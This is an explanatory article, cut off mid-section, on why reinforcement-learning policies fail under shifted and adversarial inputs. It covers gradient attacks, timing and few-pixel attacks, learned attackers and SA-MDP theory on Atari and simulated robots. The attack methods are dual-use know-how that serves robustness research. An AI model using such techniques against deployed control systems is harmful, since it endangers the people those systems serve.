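# Why reinforcement-learning policies fail on shifted and adversarial inputs, and what has been tried against it

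## What is a learned policy, and what does it mean for its inputs to shift?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that earn reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. These networks have learned to play Go and video games at a superhuman level, to control robots and to steer cars. But a policy that scores very well in training can fail when its inputs change slightly, whether the change comes from a dirty camera or from an attacker who chose it to do harm.

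### An agent that plays Atari

One example is the agent in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013). It learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, from the screen image and the score. It beat all earlier learning programs on six of the games and an expert human player on three. The system is small and old by present standards, but later experiments on attacks used the same games and input format.

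The *state* is the true situation of the environment, here the full internal memory of the emulator, the program that imitates the console. The agent does not receive the state, only an *observation*. Mnih and colleagues converted each 210 × 160 colour frame to grey, shrank and cropped it to 84 × 84 pixels, and stacked the last four frames, since a single frame of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving. The input to the network is therefore 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. An *action* is one joystick command, and the games offer between 4 and 18 of them. After each action, the agent receives a *reward*, the change in the score. During training, the team replaced every gain with +1 and every loss with −1 so that the same settings would work for all the games, but this meant the agent could not tell a big gain from a small one.

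The agent's goal is to maximise the *return*, the sum of rewards over the rest of the episode (here, one game), with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach is worth 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps is worth 0.84. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

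A *Markov decision process* (MDP) combines these pieces into one model: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The Atari agent faces the harder, *partially observable* version, because it sees only pictures, and different states can produce the same picture.

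The *action value*, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and then following the policy. In Pong, when the ball is dropping towards the lower edge, "down" might have an action value of 0.8 and "up" a value of −0.6. A policy that always takes the action with the highest value would then move the paddle down.

### How training produces the policy

*Value-based* training learns the action values. The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues has one output per joystick command, and the policy picks the command with the largest output. The learning rule uses the fact that the value of an action under the best policy equals the expected reward that follows plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose the network's output for "left" is 2.0, the agent moves left, earns 1 point, and arrives at a screen where the highest output is 1.5. With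 γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to move the output for "left" from 2.0 towards 2.485. Since the target comes from the same network, it changes whenever the weights do. Later versions make the target steadier by computing it with an older, frozen copy of the network, as Murphy explains. The agent stores its latest million frames of experience and trains on random samples from them. To explore, it also takes random actions, all the time at first and one time in ten after the first million frames.

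*Policy-gradient* training adjusts the action probabilities directly. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Several copies of the agent play for a fixed number of steps with the current policy. For every action taken, the algorithm estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better the outcome was than a separate learned estimate had predicted. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so, going over the batch several times before it collects a new one. Changing the policy too much in one step is risky because data from the old policy are poor evidence about a very different new one. PPO therefore uses an objective that stops increasing once an action's probability has moved 20 per cent in the favourable direction. For example, if "left"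 had a probability of 0.50 and turned out well, raising it past 0.60 does not improve the objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the version with this limit averaged 0.82 and the version without any limit averaged −0.39.

Under both methods, the policy determines which states it trains on. An image classifier's mistakes don't change its training pictures, which are collected beforehand, but a game-playing agent trains on the screens its own actions lead to. If the best-looking action is to move left, as Mnih and colleagues put it, samples from the left-hand side will dominate the training data, and if the preference switches to the right, the data will too. DQN reduces this effect by training on a store of old experience, whereas PPO learns only from what the current policy has just done. Even the random starting weights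 influence which states the agent sees, as Huang, Papernot and colleagues note in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), so two policies for the same game may rely on different features of the screen.

The result is patchy *state coverage*. A policy that has become good at Pong seldom reaches the positions a bad player gets into, so it gathers little new experience of them. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) lists the impossibility of fully exploring a large environment as a root cause of poor generalisation. Mnih and colleagues trained on 10 million frames, whereas the network's 28,224 inputs, with 256 grey levels each, allow about 10 to the power of 67,970 combinations. Nearly all of these look like static and will never occur in a game, but the network has an output for every one, including slightly altered game screens.

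### Noise, natural shift and the worst case

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the inputs a policy receives in use and those it received in training. The simplest kind is random noise, such as camera flicker that raises or lowers each pixel's value without a pattern. Natural shift is more systematic, as when a game has a new colour scheme or a level the agent has not played, or a robot's joint has worn loose. Korkmaz sorts changes by which part of the decision process varies: the observations, the transition probabilities, the rewards or the policy's choice of action. Noise and natural shift do not depend on the network they affect, but to make an *adversarial perturbation*, someone studies or probes the policy and chooses the change that will hurt it most.

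Within a fixed set of permitted changes, the adversarial change is the worst case. If B is the set and J(δ) is the expected return under a change δ, a perfect attacker finds the δ in B with the smallest J(δ). Random noise produces a δ from B by chance, so the average return under noise cannot be lower than that minimum. A policy that maintains its expected return under the worst change in B therefore also maintains it under every other change in B, including accidental ones.

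The argument has limits, because a policy may withstand every change in B and still fail on a change outside it. Many natural shifts lie outside B. A new colour scheme, for example, alters thousands of pixels by a large amount. A policy that fails against an attacker may still rarely fail in ordinary use, because the harmful change might almost never occur by chance. Real attacks also do not always find the worst change in B, so the damage they do is a lower bound on the damage possible within B.

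The usual way to define B is a *perturbation budget*, written ε (epsilon), which caps the size of the change. Size here needs a definition, and a common choice is the *infinity norm*, the largest change to any single input number:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

If an attacker changes one pixel by 0.001, another by −0.0004 and leaves the rest alone, the infinity norm of the change is 0.001. A budget of ε = 0.001 also lets the attacker change all 28,224 numbers at once, each by up to 0.001. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and an ordinary 8-bit image has 256 grey levels, so one level is about 0.004 and the permitted change is about a quarter of a level. The altered screen would be identical to the original if it were saved as an 8-bit image. Yet in many of the cases that Huang and colleagues tested, a budget of this size cut an Atari policy's score by half or more. The change has to reach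 the network as finer numbers than an 8-bit image can hold, so the attack suits someone with access to the computer better than someone who can only alter what the camera sees.

The L1 norm instead adds up the sizes of all the individual changes. Changing each of the 28,224 pixel values by 0.001 gives a total of about 28. An attacker limited to the same total could turn 28 pixel values from black to white and leave the rest unchanged, which a person might well notice.

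Changing each input by a quarter of a grey level can reverse a policy's decision because many tiny effects add up. Huang and colleagues start from a linear function, which shows how this happens. Let g be the value of "up" minus the value of "down", and suppose that g is a weighted sum of the 28,224 inputs. The worst allowed change moves every input by the full ε in the direction that lowers g. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.001, g falls by 28,224 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.28. Noise of the same size with random signs mostly cancels out. Its typical effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which is 168, so it comes to 168 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0017. If "up" leads by 0.1, the worst change reverses the decision and the noise almost never does. Neural networks are not linear, so the ratio of 168 to 1 is only an illustration, but they often behave almost linearly over surprisingly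 wide regions, which is why attacks built on this approximation work.

### What an attacker knows and what an attacker can touch

A budget limits how much an attacker may change the input, but attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In the *white-box* case, the attacker has the network's weights and can calculate which direction to change each pixel to do harm. In the *black-box* case, the weights are secret. An attacker who can submit observations and see the resulting actions can estimate these directions by trial and error. An attacker with no access to the network can train a substitute policy on the same game, compute perturbations against it, and rely on them to work on the target too. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations do transfer between Atari policies, though the attack weakens as the attacker knows less about how the target was trained.

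The attacker's point of access matters as much. In Pong, an attacker who can alter *observations* changes the image the network receives but not the positions of the ball and paddles. The state-adversarial Markov decision process is the standard formal model of this case. An attacker who can alter *actions* changes the joystick command, so the policy outputs "up" but the paddle moves down. An attacker who can alter the *dynamics* changes the game itself, for instance by making the ball faster after each bounce. An attacker can also control *another agent*, here the opposing paddle, and move it in legal but unusual ways without tampering with anything. The victim then receives only genuine pixels, so a limit on pixel changes does not constrain the attack.

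*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the targets of attack as the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. Corrupting the rewards or stored experience while a policy is still learning is called poisoning. It is a different problem from the attacks above, which target a finished policy, because it changes the policy's weights.

### What changes when the target acts over time

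Adversarial examples came to reinforcement learning from image classification. Huang and colleagues credit Szegedy and colleagues with discovering that a change too faint for a person to see could make a leading image classifier give the wrong answer. Policies that take images as input use much the same networks, so it was natural to expect the same weakness in them, though reinforcement learning differs from image classification in two ways.

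When an agent makes a wrong move, it changes the state and every observation that follows, and it may end up in positions that were rare in training. A classifier that mislabels one photograph doesn't affect which photograph it sees next. The harm from an agent's error may also appear late. Mnih and colleagues observe that in the Atari games, thousands of steps can separate an action from the reward it brings.

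There is also no correct label for each step. A photograph of a dog has a right answer, so an attacker can measure success by how far the classifier strays from it, but nobody has written down the right joystick command for each screen of Pong. Huang and colleagues treat the policy's own top-ranked action as the right one, which is reasonable only if the policy already plays well. Changing an action also does not necessarily lower the return. While the ball is on the far side of the screen, an attacker might reverse a dozen of the paddle's moves without affecting the score, whereas a single reversal as the ball arrives loses the point.

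## How do small changes to an input alter what an agent does?

An attacker who has a policy's weights can attack it with the same kind of calculation used to train it. Training calculates how the loss, a number that measures the network's error, would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, calculates how the loss would change if each input changed slightly, and adjusts the inputs to raise the loss.

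### One step, then many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues devised for image classifiers, does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x))

Here x is the observation and J is the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ(x) contains one number for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function reduces each number to +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

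Huang and colleagues treat the policy's own top-ranked action a* as the correct label and define the loss as J(x) = −log π(a*|x), where π(a*|x) is the probability the policy gives to that action on input x. If a two-action Pong policy gives "up" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If an altered screen lowers that probability to 0.4, the loss rises to 0.92 and "down" becomes the more likely move.

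Attacking a DQN takes an extra step. A DQN always picks the action with the highest value, and a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves that choice unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to tell which way to change the pixel. Huang and colleagues therefore convert the action values into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its value. With two actions, values of 0.8 and −0.6 become probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20. They use these probabilities only to compute the attack, and the DQN still picks the action with the highest value.

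FGSM trusts the gradient at the original screen over the whole distance ε, although the gradient may change on the way. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ)))

The clip function keeps each input value within ε of its original value. With ε = 0.01 and a step size of α = 0.0025, a pixel whose gradient stays positive reaches the limit after four steps and stays there. If the gradient changes sign, the pixel's value moves back in the other direction. PGD usually finds a more harmful change than FGSM for the same ε, but it requires a gradient calculation at every step.

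### Why random noise is a poor test

Testing with random noise can badly underestimate the effect of a chosen change of the same size, because in the earlier linear example chosen changes add up while random ones mostly cancel. For instance, a single 84 × 84 frame has 7,056 inputs. Suppose each weight has size 0.01 and each input changes by ε = 0.01, about two and a half grey levels. The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, so FGSM finds the worst change exactly and moves the score by 7,056 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.71. Random signs typically move it by about 0.008, which is 84 times less.

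Suppose "up" leads by 0.3. The chosen change turns that lead into a deficit of 0.41, whereas the random change would have to land about 36 standard deviations from its average just to erase the lead. A tester could add such noise to a billion frames, never see the paddle go the wrong way, and wrongly conclude that the policy is robust. To move the score by 0.71, typical noise would have to change each pixel by 0.84, which is most of the way from black to white.

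Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, compared random noise with FGSM on a Pong agent that used 42 × 42 frames. The agent had learned with A3C, a policy-gradient method that runs several copies of the agent in parallel. Uniform noise of up to 0.02 per pixel did it little harm and noise of up to 0.05 severely lowered its score, while FGSM succeeded at much lower levels. The noise ran from zero upwards, so it also brightened the whole picture, and this brightening doesn't cancel out across pixels. Noise centred on zero would presumably have done less damage.

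### The first results on Atari

Huang and colleagues attacked every frame of the games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained policies with DQN, A3C and TRPO, a forerunner of PPO that also limits how far the policy can change in one step. For each game and method, they trained five policies from different random starting weights, kept up to three of those that came within 80 per cent of the best score, and averaged the results over ten episodes. Policies trained with all three methods scored much lower under attack. DQN policies were the most fragile, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders when the attack limited the change to each pixel.

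For a given ε, the most damaging perturbation concentrated the same total change in a few pixels instead of spreading it over all of them. In one Pong example, it drew a fake ball below the real one. A person could see such a change, but it also transferred best to policies whose weights the attacker didn't have. In most cases, few-pixel perturbations computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm were nearly as harmful as those computed with full access to the target. Changes spread over all pixels lost more of their effect, though for most games they still lowered the policy's score substantially at larger values of ε. Keeping the weights secret is therefore weak protection when the attacker can train a policy on the same game.

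### Choosing the moment

Attacking every frame wastes effort, makes detection easier, and ignores that some mistakes do more harm than others. *Reinforcement Learning and Adversarial thinking*, a post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, points out that agents usually recover from a single wrong move. An attacker who wants to alter only a few frames therefore has to find the moments when the agent can't recover.

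Kos and Song tried to attack fewer frames in Pong, with ε = 0.001. Perturbing only every tenth frame had little effect. Computing a perturbation at every tenth frame and reusing it for the frames in between worked as well as computing a fresh one each time, which suggests that neighbouring frames are alike enough to share one. Reuse saves computation, but the attacker still has to alter every frame. A third method attacked only when the policy's estimate of its future return exceeded 1.4, which meant that the agent was predicted to score soon. It perturbed about 120 frames per episode and did far more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, which altered about 125.

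Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, chose a different signal. In an episode of L steps there are 2 to the power of L ways to decide which steps to attack, far too many to search, so they used a rule of thumb:

attack when c(x) = maxₐ π(a|x) − minₐ π(a|x) ≥ β

When the ball is far away, a Pong policy might give every move a probability near 0.33, so c, the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities, is close to zero. When the ball arrives, "up" might have 0.95 and "down" 0.01, so c is 0.94. The attack fires only when c exceeds the threshold β, so β sets how often it fires. For each chosen frame, the attack searched for a small change, of at most about 0.007 per pixel, that made the policy pick the action it had ranked last. The search method came from Carlini and Wagner, who had used it to break several defences of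 image classifiers.

On five Atari games with DQN and A3C agents, attacking an average of 25 per cent of the steps lowered the reward as much as attacking all of them. The two timing rules can choose different steps. A rule based on high expected return may attack when the agent is about to score whatever it does, which achieves nothing, and may miss the moment when the agent is about to lose a point and needs one particular move. Lin and colleagues' rule covers that moment because it is based on the policy's confidence in its choice, but a policy can also be confident about a choice that makes no difference. Neither paper tested one rule against the other.

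Lin and colleagues also designed the *enchanting attack*, which is meant to steer an agent to a chosen place. They trained a network to predict future frames of the game from a sequence of actions. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted outcome is closest to the target, samples again around those, and repeats. It then perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best plan, and plans again from wherever the agent ends up. In three of the five games, the agent reached the target within 40 steps more than 70 per cent of the time. The attack did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate.

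### A few pixels in a few frames

How little an attacker needs was the subject of Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*. They had no weights and no gradients, only the policy's action probabilities for any frame they submitted. For each attacked frame, they searched for pixel positions and new grey levels with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of a batch of guesses, then recombines them and alters them at random. The search tried to raise the following quantity, where o is the action the policy chose on the clean frame:

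D = maxⱼ≠ₒ π(j|x′) − π(o|x′)

The search can stop once D is positive, because another action has then overtaken the original one. The team allowed at most 400 evaluations per frame. Starting from the perturbation that worked on the previous attacked frame made the search much faster, and sometimes that perturbation worked again without any search.

They attacked frames where the entropy of the action probabilities was low. They scaled the entropy so that it is 1 when all actions are equally likely and near 0 when one action has almost all the probability. For example, it is about 0.12 when four actions have probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01.

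In Breakout, where a paddle keeps a ball in play, changing one pixel in frames of below-average entropy cut the reward of policies from all four training algorithms by more than half. In Qbert, changing two pixels cut a DQN's score from 10,000 points to zero. The most efficient attack was also in Breakout, where changing one pixel in an average of six frames, out of about 535, cut the DQN's score from 224 to 13.7. Part of the reason is that the player has five lives and loses one with each missed ball, so a few well-timed errors can end the game.

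These results can't be compared directly with those at ε = 0.001, because Qu and colleagues let a pixel change all the way from black to white. A policy could withstand any tiny change to all the pixels and still fail against these larger changes.

### Aiming for the worst action

Huang and colleagues used FGSM to push the policy away from its best action, regardless of which action replaced it. Suppose the action values in Pong are 0.80 for "up", 0.78 for "stay" and −0.60 for "down". A perturbation that changes "up" to "stay" succeeds under the FGSM loss but lowers the action value by only 0.02, compared with 1.40 for a change to "down".

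*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Tang and colleagues, 2017) uses action values to choose how to alter the input. Its simplest attack draws random noise several times for each observation and keeps the draw that leads to the lowest estimated value. Versions that follow a gradient towards the action with the lowest value are called MinQ. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) offers a proof that, if the policy is optimal, minimising the action value is equivalent to pushing the altered action probabilities as far as possible from the original ones, as measured by cross-entropy. Real policies are not optimal, so the proof does not cover them, and when an attack relies on a network's action values, errors in those values also affect the attack.

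Either attack can do more damage, depending on the game. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) tested both against DQN agents. In Pong, pushing the agent away from its best action lowered the score from 21 to −10, while MinQ lowered it only to 14. In the chase game RoadRunner, pushing away from the best action lowered the score from 46,278 to 17,012, while MinQ lowered it to 5,765. Two later methods try to avoid the problem. *Robust Sarsa* trains a separate action-value network to change little under small changes to the input, then uses that network to guide the attack. The *maximal action difference* attack (MAD) ignores action values and looks for the input that changes the policy's output the most.

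### Attackers that learn

All of these attacks compute each perturbation for the current step alone. An attacker who planned ahead might settle for a harmless-looking error now because it leads to a disaster ten steps later. Reinforcement learning is designed for this kind of planning, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses it to train the attacker.

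Their method, which later papers call SA-RL, rests on a simple fact. If the victim's policy stays fixed, the victim is just another part of the environment. The attacker then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the state is the true state of the game or robot, the attacker's action is a perturbation, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. At each step:

1. The attacker's network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation.
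2. The program clips the perturbation to the budget and adds it to the observation.
3. The victim acts on the altered observation, and the environment moves to its next state.
4. If the victim earns 3 points, the attacker receives −3.

A standard algorithm such as PPO can train the attacker on this experience. The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights or gradients, but it has to run the victim many times. The best policy for this new decision process is the most damaging attack possible within the budget, though a trained network only approximates it.

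Zhang and colleagues used a small grid world to show that the weakness lies partly in the policy and not just in the neural network. Their agent had no network, only an exact table of the best move for each cell. An attacker who could shift its observed position by one cell made it walk into a trap repeatedly.

Learning perturbations directly is very hard when the observation is an image, because the attacker must output one number per pixel. PA-AD, a method from Sun and colleagues, splits the job in two. A *director*, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses how the victim's behaviour should change, for example by moving probability from "up" to "down". An *actor*, which needs no training, then uses the victim's gradients to find the altered observation within the budget that pushes the behaviour furthest in that direction. On an Atari game the director outputs at most 18 numbers, one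 per joystick command, whereas an SA-RL attacker would have to output 28,224. In theory, the split does not weaken the attack. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one of the worst policies an attacker can induce lies at the outer edge of what the budget allows, so the actor can safely push as far as possible.

The comparison used simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator and standard test bed for control. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner with 17 input numbers, and Ant is a four-legged robot with 111. The attacked policies had been trained with PPO, and each attack could change every input by up to 0.15. The table gives average scores over 50 episodes, and lower scores mean a stronger attack.

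| Task | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

On Ant, random noise alone lowered the robot's score by 7 per cent, while Robust Sarsa made the robot nearly useless. The learned attackers did even more damage, driving the score far below zero, which means the robot ran the wrong way. PA-AD was clearly the strongest on Ant, where its director outputs 8 numbers instead of 111. On HalfCheetah the reduction was only from 17 numbers to 6. PA-AD would find the most damaging attack if its two parts were solved perfectly, but SA-RL found a more damaging one on HalfCheetah with the same budget.

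On Atari, however, PA-AD was the stronger attack. With the same number of training steps, SA-RL lowered the DQN's score in Pong only from 21 to 20, while PA-AD lowered it to −21, the minimum, by changing each pixel by at most 0.0002, about a twentieth of one grey level. But PA-AD needs the victim's weights, so SA-RL remains more practical for attacking a policy with few inputs without access to its weights.

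### What studies use now

The tests in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) are a good example of current practice. They covered four MuJoCo tasks, with the budgets most earlier papers had used: 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant, 0.075 for the one-legged Hopper and 0.05 for the two-legged Walker2d. Each policy faced uniform noise, MAD, PGD aimed at the estimated value, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD, and its robustness score was its lowest average return under any of them.

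Taking the minimum matters because no attack in the set was always the strongest. Against one HalfCheetah policy that had trained against a learned attacker, PGD on the action values cut the score to 1,823, while the four learned attackers in the test left it between 2,052 and 3,206. A learned attacker's strength also depends on how it was trained. Nakanishi and colleagues trained each one with PPO and again with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns a policy and its action values together from stored experience. Against a plain PPO policy on Hopper, the SA-RL attacker cut the score from 3,018 to 871 when trained with PPO, but only to 2,828 when trained with SAC. The policy would have looked robust if they had tested it only against the SAC-trained version. The set covers only small changes to each input number, so it leaves out image attacks made with diffusion models and opponents that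 defeat a policy by behaving oddly.

Random noise is worth including among the attacks because it can do serious damage by itself. On Ant, it cut the average score of a plain SAC policy from 6,583 to 996, although it hardly affected a plain PPO policy. Light Blue Touchpaper reports that the agents tested by Zhao and colleagues (2020) often did as badly under random noise as under sophisticated attacks. This is less surprising for robots than for video games, given the square-root rule from the linear example. The worst change is only about 10 times as strong as a random one with Ant's 111 inputs and about 3 times with Hopper's 11, compared with 84 times for a single Atari frame. If an attack does no more damage than noise of the same size, the result shows that the policy is fragile but doesn't show that the attack is effective.

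## How can one small change ruin a whole episode?

Because each action affects what the agent observes next, a single error can spread through the rest of an episode. One line of theory adds an attacker to the decision process and calculates how much the attacker can reduce the agent's return. Another treats the policy and its environment as a single physical system, without an attacker, and measures how quickly two runs diverge when they start from almost the same state.

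### An attacker inside the decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. It adds to an ordinary MDP an adversary ν and, for each state s, a set B(s) of observations that the adversary may show the agent. At each step the adversary picks an observation ν(s) from B(s), and the policy chooses an action with probabilities π(a|ν(s)). The next state and the reward still depend on the true state s and the chosen action.

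If the adversary's budget is ε = 0.15, B(s) contains every set of robot readings in which each number is within 0.15 of its true value. The adversary follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. A partially observable MDP cannot represent this situation because it fixes the probability of each observation in advance, while the adversary tailors observations to the policy it is attacking.

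The value of a state under the strongest adversary, written Ṽ(s), satisfies this equation:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γṼ(s′)]

The bracket holds the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The inner sum averages it over the states that can follow the true state s, and the outer sum averages over actions, using the policy's action probabilities given ŝ. The adversary picks the ŝ that makes the total smallest. Since Ṽ also appears on the right, the adversary takes later harm into account.

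In a small environment, a computer can solve the equation by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99 about 460 passes are enough to make the error a hundred times smaller. Robots and video games have far too many states for a table, so attackers there train a network instead.

### Why the best policy may have to be random

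In an ordinary MDP, some policy without any randomness is always at least as good as every other policy in every state. Zhang and colleagues show with a three-state example that neither part of this survives an attack on observations. Picture the states as three rooms and give the agent two actions, "stay" and "move on" to the next room (from room 3 back to room 1). Room 1 pays 1 point for moving on, rooms 2 and 3 pay 1 point for staying, and everything else pays nothing. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may report any room as any other. (The transition list printed in the appendix conflicts with its own rewards; these rules are the ones that reproduce its values.)

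Without an adversary, the best policy moves on from room 1 and then stays in room 2 forever, earning a point at every step for a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Suppose an adversary reports room 2 whenever the agent is in room 1, and room 1 whenever it is in room 2 or 3. The same policy now stays in room 1 and moves on from rooms 2 and 3, so the agent never earns a point.

The same happens to every non-random policy that uses both actions, because the adversary can always show the agent a room that triggers the wrong action. Among non-random policies, only "always stay" and "always move" avoid this, because they don't depend on what the agent sees. A coin flip doesn't depend on it either, and earns half a point per step on average. The table gives each policy's value by starting room. The last two rows are not in the paper but follow from the same equation.

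| Policy, under the strongest adversary | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the ordinary MDP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |

No non-random policy matches the coin flip in all three rooms, but no random policy is best in all three either. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from rooms 2 and 3, as "always stay" does, and more than 0 from room 1. To earn anything from room 1, the agent must sometimes move on when it sees room 1. The adversary can then show it room 1 while it is in room 2, which lowers the value of room 2 below 100. Similarly, raising the probability of staying from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the values of rooms 2 and 3 but lowers the value of room 1.

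This adversary is far more powerful than one that shifts each reading by 0.15, and the agent in the example has no memory. An agent that kept track of its past rewards could partly work out which room it was in. Zhang and colleagues leave policies with memory to later work. But the example shows a worse failure than their grid world does, because a policy that is optimal in the ordinary sense earns nothing.

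### How much return can the attacker take?

The coin flip loses nothing under attack because its action probabilities are the same for every observation. Zhang and colleagues extend this idea to policies that change only a little within B(s). They measure the change by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If a policy gives "up" and "down" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the true screen and 0.8 and 0.2 on the altered one, the distance is (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. Let D be the largest such distance over all states and all permitted observations. Their theorem is:

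largest loss of value in any state ≤ α · D, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|

Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.99. Then γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900 and α is 19,802. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so an attack can lower the return by at most 200. The bound is informative only if D is below 200/19,802, or about 0.01. If a policy's action probabilities can shift by 5 percentage points (D = 0.05), the bound is 990, nearly five times the largest possible loss. A DQN always picks a single action, so D equals 1 if one permitted change flips its choice in any state, even one it never visits.

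The printed constant also seems to be about 1 per cent too small. The proof uses a bound from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) and appears to drop a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one term. The standard identity for the difference in return between two policies, which *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) restates, gives α = 2 · max|R|/(1 − γ)², or 20,000. The correction makes no practical difference, but the simpler form makes it clearer why the constant is so large. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) = 100 reflects the number of steps on which the attacker can cause a mistake, and the other reflects the number of steps over which each mistake can keep lowering the reward.

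Whether the second factor applies depends on the task. Suppose a robot on a ledge earns 1 point per step and, once it falls, loses 1 point per step forever. If an attacker can add 0.001 to its chance of falling at each step, the expected loss is 18.2 points, close to the 20 that the bound allows. If the robot could climb back at once and lost only 2 points per fall, the expected loss from the same attacker would be 0.2. The bound is therefore nearly exact when mistakes are irreversible and the attacker's influence is tiny, but about a hundred times too large when the agent recovers immediately. In practice, researchers have used the bound less as a guarantee than as a reason to train policies whose action probabilities vary little within B(s).

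### Small differences that grow

The SA-MDP adversary acts at every step. A single nudge can have lasting effects if the system itself makes small differences larger.

When neither the policy nor the simulator has any randomness, the two together form a fixed rule, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ)), and the same starting state always leads to the same episode. Now start a second run a tiny distance d₀ away. In many systems the distance after t steps is roughly

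dₜ ≈ d₀ · e^(λt)

where λ is the *maximal Lyapunov exponent*. Its exact definition takes the limit of a vanishingly small starting gap and then of a long time:

λ = lim(t→∞) lim(ŝ₀→s₀) (1/t) · ln(|sₜ − ŝₜ| / |s₀ − ŝ₀|)

The starting gap must be vanishingly small because a finite gap stops growing once it is as large as the region the system moves in. The two runs converge if λ is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive.

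A system described by N numbers has N Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction. Their sum is the rate at which the volume of a small cloud of starting states grows. If the largest exponent is positive and the sum is negative, the cloud stretches in some directions while its volume shrinks. The runs then stay within a bounded region but never settle onto a common path, which is what chaos means here.

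One trained policy for a walking robot had a Lyapunov exponent (λ) of 0.1614 per step, so a small gap between two runs grows by 17.5 per cent per step and doubles about every 4.3 steps. The gap grows from 0.0001 to 1 in about 57 steps (ln(10,000)/0.1614), and an episode lasts 1,000. Measuring the starting state 100 times more accurately delays this point by only 29 steps. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) takes 1/λ, the *Lyapunov time*, as the horizon of useful prediction. This is about 6 steps for this policy, although the horizon also depends on how accurate the starting measurement is.

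### Trained policies on seven control tasks

The walking policy comes from *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024), which used seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of physics simulations. In Pointmass, the agent moves a point to a target and holds it there. In Cartpole Balance, it keeps a pole upright on a cart, and in Cartpole Swingup, it must first swing the pole up. In the other four tasks, the agent controls either a two-legged Walker that must stand, walk or run, or a two-legged Cheetah that must run.

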